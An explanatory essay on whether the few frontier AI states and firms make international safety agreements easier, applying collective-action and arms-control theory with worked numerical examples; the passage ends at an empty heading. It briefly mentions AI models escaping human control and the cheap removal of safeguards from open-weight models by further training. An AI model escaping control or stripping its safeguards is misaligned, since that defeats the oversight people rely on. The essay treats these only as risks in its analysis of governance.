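# Does a small number of frontier AI states and firms make international agreements easier?

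## The few states and firms at the AI frontier, and what an agreement between them would be

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that performs at or near the best level of its day. At the end of 2026, a handful of companies train such models, nearly all of them American or Chinese. Governments and researchers worry that people will misuse the models for cyberattacks or to make biological and other weapons, and that the models may malfunction, in the worst case by escaping human control. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for dealing with these risks, gives three reasons why researchers want agreements between states in addition to domestic law: the supply chain for AI hardware crosses borders, so checking on anyone requires cooperation; the harms also cross borders; and states that compete with each other may neglect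 safety. People disagree about whether the small number of frontier developers makes such agreements easier to reach, partly because they count different things.

### Who is at the frontier

Lists of frontier AI companies usually include five American ones: OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok), which some rankings now call SpaceXAI. The Chinese companies usually included are DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and the phone maker Xiaomi (MiMo). The main company outside both countries is Mistral, in Paris.

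These firms' models are not equally capable. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score, the Intelligence Index. On 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, OpenAI's best model had 57 and Google's had 50. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, the highest of any open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the trained parameters (the weights) so that anyone with enough hardware can run or change it. However, Moonshot had not yet published Kimi's weights. Among models whose weights were already public, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 tied for the highest score at 32, below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. No open-weight Mistral model in the index can therefore have scored above 32.

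Three weeks later the order was different. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI between 9 and 18 November, with Alibaba's Qwen4-Max in between. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third with 60 points. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives the leader's score as 65. Google had been closer to Moonshot than to Anthropic in October but was back in the leading group by mid-November, so any list of frontier firms should be dated.

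### Why they are few

Training a frontier model takes specialised chips, data centres to house and power them, a great deal of money, and staff who know how to run the process. Developers measure the computing power used in training, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. The Biden administration's executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would take about 29,000 chips a hundred days, assuming each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, roughly what a leading chip of 2023 manages in practice. Few organisations can buy or rent that many chips.

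Investment is similarly concentrated. Caixin Global (2026), reporting on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, puts total AI investment at $581.7 billion and private investment in the United States at $285.9 billion. The same report counts 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) estimated that the United States and China together controlled more than two-thirds of the world's compute.

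Klyman and Piliero write that governments have no monopoly on chips, talent or scientific know-how, and point out that in 2023 firms built 51 notable machine-learning models while governments built two. In the early nuclear age, by contrast, the state owned the laboratory. A government that wants to promise something about frontier AI therefore has to promise it on behalf of private companies. Legal authority over a frontier firm belongs to its host government, which in practice means Washington or Beijing.

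### How many depends on where the line is

The number of frontier actors changes with how far behind the leader a firm may be and still count.

| Distance from the leader, November 2026 | Firms | Host governments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the very top | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Washington |
| Within about six months | The same three and Meta; on some measures Moonshot and Alibaba | Washington; on some measures Beijing |
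| Within about a year | All of these, and probably xAI, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi | Washington and Beijing |

Which firms rank at the top depends on the test. On Arena, a website where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, Google, Meta and Anthropic filled the whole top ten in the last full week of November, and OpenAI had no model there. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on that ranking by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the best Chinese model 22nd overall but Alibaba's Qwen4-Max ninth at building web pages. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came first outright on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of nine tests that Artificial Analysis ran in October. So Chinese models reach the very top on some specific tasks but not in general ability.

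China is close to the six-month line. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps its own capabilities index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, which would put China just outside. But Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, a group that Chinese firms now lead, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months, which would put at least one Chinese firm inside. The four-month figure is itself uncertain, because the gap averaged eight points on the index, and at the 14 points a year by which Epoch AI finds the frontier rising, eight points take nearly seven months.

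The size of the Chinese models' lag is also unclear from Arena's user votes. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released at the end of May, scored 1482 in late November. Models from Moonshot and Alibaba scored slightly higher, so the Chinese models look no more than six months behind. But two older Claude models scored above 1500, ahead of every Chinese model, so the lag looks longer when measured against them. IT之家 notes that the votes reflect what users like rather than ability.

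With a one-year cutoff, China nearly always counts as a frontier state (the largest gap Epoch AI has measured is 14 months), but which of its firms count is partly guesswork. Lowering the bar increases the share of Chinese firms on the list. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* describes a November ranking of 19 models by SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, which includes models from eleven Chinese developers. Tencent, ByteDance and the food-delivery company Meituan are on it, as are the five firms named earlier. Google's leading model scored about 74, Moonshot's 61 and Xiaomi's better one 36.

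The choice of tests can also change whether a firm counts as being at the frontier, even if its models stay the same. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests in its index, and for the first time based most of the index on private questions or held-out answers. When it did, the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12.

For an agreement between states, the number of host governments (the table's right-hand column) matters more than the number of frontier firms (the middle column), and it varies much less. There are between three and ten or more frontier firms, but only one or two host governments. France would be a third if the definition were loose enough to include Mistral. Some people call AI a two-player game because they are counting governments, while others call it crowded, usually because they are counting firms.

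### Kinds of agreement

States, not firms, are the parties to a treaty, although a treaty may oblige states to regulate firms. Scholefield and colleagues call a treaty with two parties bilateral and one with more than two multilateral. For AI, it helps to split the multilateral category. A minilateral agreement is made among a few chosen states. An example is the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 group of rich democracies produced in 2023. A multilateral agreement, in the narrower sense, is open to most or all states, like the United Nations climate convention. These types of agreement can also be stages of one process. For instance, the campaign group PauseAI wants a treaty that creates an international AI safety agency, but gives priority to bringing in the United States and China, then the European Union.

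Two states or a hundred can sign a binding treaty, or they can make matching public statements that have no legal force. Some researchers expect treaties on AI to take too long and prefer soft law (voluntary codes, standards and resolutions). Others favour a framework convention, in which states first agree to broad aims and a procedure, then add firm obligations through protocols. The climate convention works this way.

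How many parties an agreement needs depends largely on whether it limits how those who have a technology use it or tries to stop others from acquiring it. Klyman and Piliero give examples of both. The Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union restricts dangerous manoeuvres, such as operating very close to the other side, but does not limit the fleets. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to use cyber operations to steal intellectual property, though neither could prevent the other from having the means to do it. Each of these agreements needed only two governments. To prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, by contrast, the United States has arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium.

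An AI deal between two governments is therefore easiest to picture as a limit on their own conduct. Preventing others from acquiring advanced AI would mean controlling advanced chips, which involves every country that makes them, and keeping the weights of strong models secret, which involves every firm that has one. Klyman and Piliero think controlling chips is possible but keeping weights secret is close to hopeless, since anyone can copy a published model and cheaply remove its safeguards with some further training.

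### What a deal might contain

The least demanding item is an incident channel, a line of communication for serious AI accidents, which the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up. It commits neither country to building less AI. A notification duty goes a little further. The Incidents at Sea Agreement requires each side to warn the other of dangerous manoeuvres, and Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar duty for AI incidents or the start of a large training run. They also propose that the two sides jointly pledge to limit the use of AI in influence operations and share safety technology, as the Americans once did with the Soviets on permissive action links, the coded locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working without authorisation.

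Shared testing requires more, because someone has to examine the models. The British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models for dangerous abilities, have already jointly tested one model each from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the simplest tests, the tester asks the model questions and reads the answers, which any customer can do. Deeper tests require access to the model's weights. As Scholefield and colleagues explain, an institute may be able to get that access only for models developed in its own country, so each party would have to accept the other's results. When they wrote in 2025, China had no single official institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together covered the same work. The British institute has said that such tests cannot certify a model as safe.

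More demanding agreements would set common rules on security against theft or require audits of how a company handles risk, and the most demanding would limit training itself. Most proposals for such limits set a compute threshold and regulate training above it. Compute suits this purpose because it is physical, measurable and comes from a concentrated supply chain. Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty under which a network of safety institutes would audit developers above the threshold and have the power to pause their work. Other proposals would let only a joint international laboratory train models above a certain size, and a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge would prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

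The compute threshold determines how many parties and firms such a deal involves. Proposals range from 10²¹ FLOP, in a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to PauseAI's 10²⁵. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a single chip passes 10²¹ in about a month, so a rule at that level would apply to a vast number of people far from the frontier. Reaching 10²⁵ takes nearly 3,000 chips running for a hundred days. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so the group able to build a model of a given ability grows every year unless the parties keep lowering the threshold. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet at least once a year to review it.

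Some argue that agreement is easier because there are few frontier firms and even fewer governments hosting them, so the United States and China could settle between themselves what a conference of nearly two hundred states could not. Critics reply that these two are rivals, each worried about what the other would gain, and that agreement is hardest between such pairs. Others, including Klyman and Piliero, doubt that two governments are enough, because AI development already extends across tens of firms and countries.

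## The case that few parties make a deal feasible

The idea that small groups cooperate more easily than large ones goes back to the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*. Olson wrote about public goods, which everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped pay for them. A member who pays bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so each would rather let others pay, which economists call free-riding. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom quotes his conclusion that self-interested people will not serve their common interest "unless the number of individuals in a group is quite small", or unless coercion or some other special device makes them. Nobody can coerce the United States or China, so the exception for small groups is very important to an agreement between them.

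Restraint in AI is a public good in this sense. If American firms hold back a model that might escape human control, people in China and Brazil are safer too, although the lost revenue is an American loss. Olson thought small groups did better because each member's share of the benefit is larger. Take a safeguard that costs a state 10 and is worth 12 to the world. A state that received all 12 would adopt it alone. If two states split the benefit equally, neither will act alone, because it would spend 10 to get 6. But if both adopt the safeguard, each gets 12 and comes out 2 ahead. If two hundred states split the benefit, each gets 0.06 from each adoption, so a deal between any two of them would give each only 0.12 for its 10.

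The sociologist Pamela Oliver and a co-author argue that this theory of group size conflicts with empirical research on voluntary collective action. They argue that the research makes sense because larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. The objection is weaker for a limit on frontier AI. Every extra volunteer helps a campaign, but most states have no frontier training to give up, so a hundred more signatures would add little restraint.

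### Why numbers hurt

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, applied the argument to states. "Anarchy" here means only that no authority above governments can enforce their promises. Oye argues that whether governments cooperate anyway depends on what each gains by keeping or breaking a deal, how much they value future dealings, and how many of them there are. He gives three reasons why more parties make cooperation harder.

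A deal is harder to negotiate with more parties, because governments take longer to notice that they share an interest and then to settle terms. Oye compares the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which two governments had to find a way to avoid nuclear war, with the summer of 1914, when it was hard even to work out which governments mattered and what each wanted. Part of the difference is the number of relationships to manage, which is one for two states, ten for five, and 19,900 for two hundred. Each state also has to guess what all the others will do. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two crises differed in many other ways, including that both sides in 1962 knew what nuclear weapons could do.

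More parties also make cheating more likely and harder to identify. Oye points out that every additional state raises the chance of including one that cares little about the future, is too weak at home to carry out its own policy, or cannot tell whether others are complying. Suppose each party has an independent one-in-twenty chance of breaking the deal each year, and one breach ends it. The deal would then last about ten years on average with two parties, between four and five years with five, and less than two years with twenty.

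Finally, punishment gets harder to organise as the number of parties grows. Between two states, tit-for-tat (answering each move in kind) works well because retaliation falls on the cheater alone. Oye gives the example of twenty prisoners, any one of whom could convict them all by confessing. If the other nineteen answer one man's confession by confessing too, they punish each other as well as him, and nobody has a reason to stay silent next time. The alliances of 1914 had a similar effect, since retaliating against one member meant retaliating against all.

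Oye thought institutions could give large groups some of the advantages of small ones. CoCom, the committee through which NATO members and Japan controlled exports to the Soviet Union, kept a list of banned goods, so members knew what counted as cheating and had no reason to retaliate over anything else. A deal among fewer states, however, usually brings smaller gains, and outsiders it harms may try to undermine it. Some deals also cannot work with fewer members. A country can open its market to a single partner, but an embargo on a critical technology fails if even one supplier keeps selling.

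The number of parties is also only one of Oye's three conditions. If either side would rather race than have both hold back, perhaps because it cares about relative gains (what it gets compared with its rival), no deal is possible, however few the parties. Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, the concluding essay of the same collection, add that whether reciprocity works depends on how issues are linked and on the institutions in which states negotiate. Linkage probably favours a deal between two large powers. The United States and China will keep trading with each other, and either could answer a breach on AI with a tariff. But linkage also means that a dispute about something else could end an AI deal.

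### Testing the theory with numbers

Game theorists usually model such problems as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the others do, but all are worse off if everyone cheats than if no one does. Players who meet only once will therefore cheat, but if they expect to meet again, each has to weigh the gain from cheating now against the cooperation it would lose later.

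Let n states decide in every period whether to restrain themselves. Restraint costs a state c and gives every state, itself included, a benefit b. Assume that c is more than b, so no state restrains itself alone, and less than nb, so all gain if all do it. The states agree that a single defection ends cooperation for good. While the deal holds, each gets nb − c per period. A defector saves its own cost and still enjoys the restraint of the others, so it gets (n − 1)b once and nothing afterwards. Let w be the weight a state puts on the next period relative to the present one, so that a state with a w of 0.5 values a benefit next period half as much as the same benefit now. Keeping the deal pays if

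w ≥ (c − b) / ((n − 1)b)

The lower this threshold, the less patience the deal requires. Whether the threshold rises or falls with n depends on how b changes as states join. The table shows two cases, both with c set at 10. In the middle column, each state's restraint is always worth 6 to every state. In the right-hand column, the total benefit of everyone's restraint is always 12 for each state, so b shrinks as n grows.

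| Number of states | Threshold if b stays at 6 | Threshold if nb stays at 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| 200 | 0.003 | 0.83 |

With b fixed, larger groups appear to do better. Five cooperating states earn 20 each per period, and a defector gets 24 once and then nothing, so even a rather impatient government keeps the deal. Two cooperating states earn only 2 each, and a defector gets 6. When the total is fixed instead, five states also earn just 2 each, but a defector gets 9.6, so they must be more patient than two states would to keep the deal. Adding states still makes the deal only modestly harder to sustain, because the patience threshold never exceeds 0.83 however many join.

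Which column fits AI depends on where the danger comes from. If every country with a frontier firm is a separate source of accidents that could harm everyone, each new country's restraint is worth as much as the last one's, and b stays fixed. If five countries divide up the frontier training that two used to do, the total stays fixed, but each country would probably also give up less by restraining itself. If each of the five gives up 4 instead of 10, the threshold falls back to 0.17. Adding countries therefore makes agreement harder in this game only if each state's restraint achieves less while the state gives up nearly as much as before.

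The game leaves out all of Oye's reasons for thinking that having few parties helps. It assumes that negotiation takes no time or effort, that every state sees every defection at once, and that all of them carry out the punishment. So although the result appears to count against the claim, it cannot show that difficulties with negotiation, detection and punishment don't matter.

### Why punishers must be willing to punish

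Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, pointed out that two widely held beliefs did not fit together, namely that states can sustain cooperation by reciprocity and that only a small number of states can do so. The game theory results that support the first belief, called folk theorems, hold for any number of sufficiently patient players, so by themselves they give small groups no advantage. Barrett says an infinitely repeated game can explain why countries cooperate, which a one-shot game cannot, but not why they sometimes fail to.

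Barrett thought the problem was that the punishment isn't credible. If one defection ends cooperation for good, every state gets nothing from then on, including those that kept their word. Carrying out this threat is rational for each state individually, because no state does better by restraining itself while the others refuse. But the states can negotiate, and all of them would prefer to forgive the defector and start again. A government that foresees this will not take the threat seriously. Barrett therefore also requires a treaty to be collectively rational, meaning that the states that have to punish a defector must not prefer, as a group, to forgive it.

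He finds a milder rule that can pass this test. After a defection, the cheater has to make amends by restraining itself for one period while all the others do not. Then everyone goes back to cooperating. During the punishment each of the others gets b, from the cheater's restraint, and pays nothing. If they forgave the cheater at once they would get nb − c. They are willing to punish only if b is at least as large as nb − c, which means that

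n ≤ 1 + c/b

With c at 10 and b at 6, the limit is 2.67, so two states can sustain the deal but three cannot. In a group of three, the two punishing states would get 6 each while the cheater made amends, but 8 each if they forgave it. The same numbers had made cooperation look easier with every state that joined. If the total benefit is instead fixed at 12, forgiving always yields 2 each, so punishment remains credible until b falls below 2, and up to six states can cooperate. Barrett's condition therefore reverses the order of the two cases. When each new member makes cooperation worth more, the others lose more by suspending it, so they would rather forgive.

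Barrett also lets states that restrain themselves gain more from each other's restraint than outsiders do. If that benefit is d, the limit becomes (b + c)/d. With b at 2, d at 3 and c at 10, at most four states can cooperate. With b and d both at 1 and c at 149, the limit is 150, nearly every state in the 1980s, but each gives up 149 to gain 150. In this model, a global deal holds when its members gain little from it, and the limit is tightest when the gains are large. Two states can always cooperate if they are patient enough, whatever the values of b, c and d, but no larger group has that guarantee.

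In a second version of the model, states that sign a treaty always comply, but any state may decline to sign. Suppose there are five states, and each state's restraint has a cost of 4 to itself and a benefit of 3 to every state. Two states sign and three stay out, and the signatories gain 2 each while the outsiders gain 6 each. Two states can therefore gain from a deal that the others don't join, provided that each benefits more from their joint restraint than it loses through its own. If each state's restraint instead had a cost of 10 and a total benefit of 12 split equally among the five, two signatories would each bear the cost of 10 for a benefit of only 4.8. The case for a deal between Washington and Beijing therefore depends partly on how much of the danger the two can remove by themselves.

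The model is quite simplified. It assumes that states are identical and can punish only by withdrawing their own restraint, and it covers only the conditions for full cooperation. Barrett stresses that other punishments can raise the limit. Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and he credits the protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members for deterring free-riders.

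### Two proposals for AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty that deliberately limits how many countries make decisions at first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². The agreement is meant to include nearly every country eventually, but the United States and China would be the only initial members of its governing Executive Council. The council would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the head of a technical body. It could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

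The case for building an agreement around the United States and China rests partly on their power. The two countries host most frontier development, no agreement would work without both, and Scher and colleagues expect that together they could bring in almost everyone else. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint pause without wider enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next closest actor caught up. They consider that too short, but by their estimates China's participation would make the pause about four times as long.

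The rest of the reasoning resembles Oye's point about negotiation. Scher and colleagues want to limit how many parties must consent to a change, so that the agreement stays quick and flexible. An AI treaty needs this more than most because the compute required for a given level of ability falls to a third every year, according to an estimate they cite. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 10²³ within two years to keep the same models out of reach. The draft would restrict the research behind this trend and let the head of the technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency. Such a change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Reaching a decision in that time is plausible for two governments but not for a conference of two hundred.

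Having few parties also keeps routine approvals manageable. Any run between the two thresholds would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If twenty governments had that role, it would need twenty approvals. The weakness is that the council decides by consensus, and with only two members it has no majority to break a deadlock. If the two governments stop cooperating, an emergency limit expires by default, and the old threshold stays in place while algorithms improve.

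In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a set of proposals from the University of Cambridge, Belfield (2024) argues that regulators of frontier AI can concentrate on five to ten large companies, and that the chip supply chain is even more concentrated. Many of its steps have only one to three suppliers, whereas each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. He proposes an International AI Agency to set safety standards and monitor compliance, and a Secure Chips Agreement under which members would sell the most advanced chips only to countries that meet those standards.

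The chip agreement would need the active participation of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A registry to track the chips could start with reports from six companies, including the designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. The rules could also leave nearly all other computing alone. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip.

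The other four states are allies or partners of the United States, and China is not in the group. Belfield thinks the agency, too, would more likely form without China, because of general antagonism between China and the United States, Chinese objections to chip export controls, and Western fears of espionage. His proposal and MIRI's both rely on small numbers, but MIRI's council contains the two governments that host the frontier firms, while Belfield's group consists of the countries that can cut off the supply of chips. His group is easier to assemble but leaves out China, one of the two governments whose restraint matters most.

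Belfield's plan would punish a country that breaks the rules by withholding chips, which does little harm to the others apart from lost sales. The punishment would last because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot rely on a stockpile. Belfield also discusses a hardware feature that would slow or stop a chip unless it kept receiving a signed certificate, which would let members disable diverted chips. Barrett credits this kind of penalty for the Montreal Protocol's success.

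However, it is also an embargo, so Oye's warning applies. Every important supplier has to take part, and any one of the five could wreck the scheme by defecting. The embargo may also hurt less than Belfield expected. He wrote in 2024 that the existing controls had mostly succeeded in limiting China's access to high-end chips, yet Chinese models have remained on average only months behind American ones. His whole argument assumes that progress will keep depending on large amounts of compute, and he says better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken it.

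### Which of Oye's reasons apply to AI

Easier negotiation is the advantage of small numbers that most clearly applies to AI. A deal on AI would have technical terms and need frequent revision, and much of what it would regulate did not exist a few years ago. Each additional government with a veto slows every revision, and an agreement that is revised too slowly falls behind the technology.

Oye's point about cheating applies only partly here. With two governments, there is less chance of including an unreliable one, and if one of them must have committed a breach, each knows which one did. But a company can break the agreement even when the government with authority over it complies. The source of a breach can also be unclear, since a cyberattack by an AI system might come from the other party or from criminals using an open-weight model in a third country. Having only two signatories doesn't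 make a hidden data centre easier to find either. The small number of chip suppliers does, but it would help just as much if fifty states had signed.

The argument about punishment depends on how dangerous one thinks frontier AI is. If the risks are serious but limited, two parties have the advantage that Oye and Barrett describe, since when one cheats, the other can resume training and the loss falls mainly on the cheater. If MIRI is right that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, no government should believe a threat to resume training, because carrying it out could also kill those who made it.

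On that view the situation is closer to what Oye calls a stag hunt. The hunters catch a stag if they all hold their positions, but any hunter can leave to chase a rabbit, which gives him a smaller meal and the others nothing. No hunter wants to leave if he trusts the others to stay, so the hunters need reassurance more than punishment. Small numbers help a lot here, because one deserter is enough to lose the stag. If each party has the one-in-twenty chance of a breach used earlier, two parties both hold firm for a year 90 percent of the time, and twenty parties do so 36 percent of the time. But the hunt only works if everyone who could scare off the stag has joined it, and if the hunters believe the stag is worth more than the rabbit. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

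## The case that two rivals are the hardest pair

The United States and China are each other's main rival, which can make agreement difficult even if two governments may find it easier to negotiate than two hundred. A deal that benefits both can still leave one of them weaker in their next dispute, and inspectors who check on a rival may learn things their own government could use in a war. Scholars who stress these problems think rivalry matters more than the number of parties, and some of their arguments imply that agreement is hardest with exactly two.

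### When states compare their gains

Suppose a deal on AI is worth 10 to the United States and 13 to China. If each looks only at its own gain, both sign. But China could turn its extra 3 into military or commercial strength, which may worry an American government that expects further disputes with China. Realists, who hold that states must put their own security first because no higher authority protects them, regard such worries as a major reason states fail to cooperate.

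Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that the problem is serious between two states but shrinks when there are more. A simplified formula shows why. Let r, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a state puts on doing better than others. Then it values a deal at

(1 − r) × own gain + r × (own gain − average gain of all other states)

With r at 0.8 and only two states, the United States values the deal at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (10 − 13) = −0.4, so it refuses, although the deal would have made it better off.

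If two states out of n make a deal that gives each of them g and the outsiders nothing, each values it at g(1 − r/(n − 1)). That is 0.2g if the two are alone, 0.6g with one outsider and 0.8g with three. The value rises with more outsiders because each partner gains on them even if it gains nothing on the other partner. A single outsider is enough to make the lopsided deal acceptable to the United States, which would then value it at 4.8. The two superpowers had this kind of motive when they worked together to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons.

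The formula assumes that a state compares itself equally with every other state, which is doubtful for Washington and Beijing. If the United States gives China 90 percent of the weight and the outsider 10 percent, it values the lopsided deal at only 0.64, and at 97 percent it refuses the deal again. Snidal himself accepted that relative gains may matter when a few states dominate. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Joseph Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of answering it. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, also thinks the result for larger numbers of states depends on inaccurate assumptions.

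Outsiders can even make a deal less attractive if they share its benefits without contributing. According to a project summary in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research it funds, Snidal's conclusions fail for public goods. The earlier example of AI restraint shows how they could. A state that restrains itself loses 10 and gives every state, itself included, 6. If two of three states restrain themselves, each comes out 2 ahead, while the third gains 12. With r at 0.8, each of the two would value the deal at 0.4 if they were alone, but at −3.6 with the outsider present. This matters only if they see the outsider as a competitor. Washington is unlikely to mind if Brazil becomes safer, but it might mind if a third country used the pause to catch up.

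States can also divide the gains differently. If China hands over 0.3 of its 13, the United States values the deal at 0.14 and signs. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, therefore argues that relative gains block a deal only if the states cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves their relative power, and also cannot promise not to exploit an advantage later. He criticizes realists for not explaining when such a division is impossible. Dividing the benefits this way may be difficult in AI, since a government can offer lower tariffs in return for a concession but can hardly hand over part of a military lead. If a deal does shift power, reciprocity becomes less useful, because the side that has fallen behind can no longer retaliate as effectively.

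### Why rivals refuse inspections

Arming is expensive, so rivals should often prefer to agree on limits and save the money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) examines why they seldom do. It finds the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, insufficient because a state that complies can prove it by letting the other side look wherever it wants. Fear of cheating doesn't explain why states don't allow such inspections.

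In their model, one state could arm and the other monitors it. (They get similar results when both can arm.) The monitoring state offers concessions in return for restraint and withdraws them if it discovers cheating. Let λ be the chance that a secret arms programme succeeds in any one period, k its cost per period, and G the value of success to the cheat, compared with what it would get as punishment. Let τ be the chance that the monitoring state detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. Finally, let S be what the deal saves the two states together, which is also the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward. Leaving out discounting, the deal deters secret cheating if

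[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The right-hand side is the expected profit from cheating for one period. The left-hand side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, which happens if the other side either catches the programme or sees the finished weapons. If λ is 0.1, k is 1, G is 100 and S is 20, the expected profit is 9, and monitoring has to catch the programme 39 percent of the time. If the programme is twice as likely to succeed in each period, the required detection rate rises to 94 percent. Technologies that a state can develop quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

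Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. Sometimes satellites and spies are good enough to meet it, and the states can make a "closed deal", without inspections. Otherwise the monitored state has to let inspectors in, and inspectors looking for forbidden weapons will also see permitted ones, weak defences and officials who might join a coup. That information helps the monitoring state if it later decides to attack.

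Monitoring must therefore also meet a security requirement, which is that it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information than keep the deal. In the example, the deal saves 20. The monitored state will expel the inspectors and arm openly unless it gets at least 9 of that, so at most 11 is left for the monitoring state. Suppose the monitoring state's own intelligence would catch a programme 20 percent of the time, so inspections have to add about 20 percentage points to the chance of detection. If every ten points reveal secrets worth 3 in a war, the secrets are worth 6 in total, which is less than 11, and a deal is possible. If every ten points reveal secrets worth 8, the total is 16, and no division of the savings satisfies both states.

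Trust doesn't matter in this model. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, two rivals could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because under perfect monitoring a state could achieve no more by cheating than by arming without a deal. Rivals fail to agree because inspectors also see too much that has nothing to do with compliance.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

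Coe and Vaynman test the model on three sets of negotiations that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. One set involves Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. The United States still invaded in 2003, largely to end those programmes, because American intelligence could not tell from outside whether they had stopped. It had discovered much of what Iraq was still hiding in the 1990s only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

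Inspections could have settled whether Iraq still had banned weapons, but the sites that inspectors most needed to see were also vital to Saddam's personal security. His Special Security Office both concealed weapons work and guarded him, and his palaces were big enough to hide a laboratory. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspectors almost exclusively at these sensitive sites, and American officials took the obstruction as proof that it had weapons. A common alternative explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he was still armed. Coe and Vaynman reject this, citing research by Gregory Koblentz that draws on captured recordings of Saddam's meetings.

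Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so the British Admiralty expected to hear about any cheating without sending inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription could expand an army quickly. Limits on armies and air forces would therefore have required inspections, which France demanded and Britain refused. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspections would expose Britain's shortage of war supplies, the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against Germany, and the French would have stopped believing the promise if they had seen the shortage. Britain was hiding its weakness from a friend, and more than two powers were negotiating, so the problem of inspections exposing weakness is not limited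 to pairs of rivals.

American and Soviet negotiators knew about the trade-off from the start. The CIA noted in a 1951 report that more thorough inspections would catch more Soviet cheating but reveal more American secrets. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964. Similar talks produced SALT I in 1972 because satellites could by then count missiles in their silos. The later treaty on intermediate-range missiles covered mobile launchers, which satellites could miss. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides agreed on narrower inspections in 1987, after Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence.

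The trade-off therefore depends partly on how much governments value their secrets, which can change. It also depends on how open the countries already are. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to reach agreements with each other more easily, because outsiders can learn so much about them without inspections. China is less open, so this is not encouraging for a deal with it. A neutral inspector who reported only whether each side was complying would avoid the trade-off in principle, but both sides would have to trust the inspector.

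### Holding out for better terms

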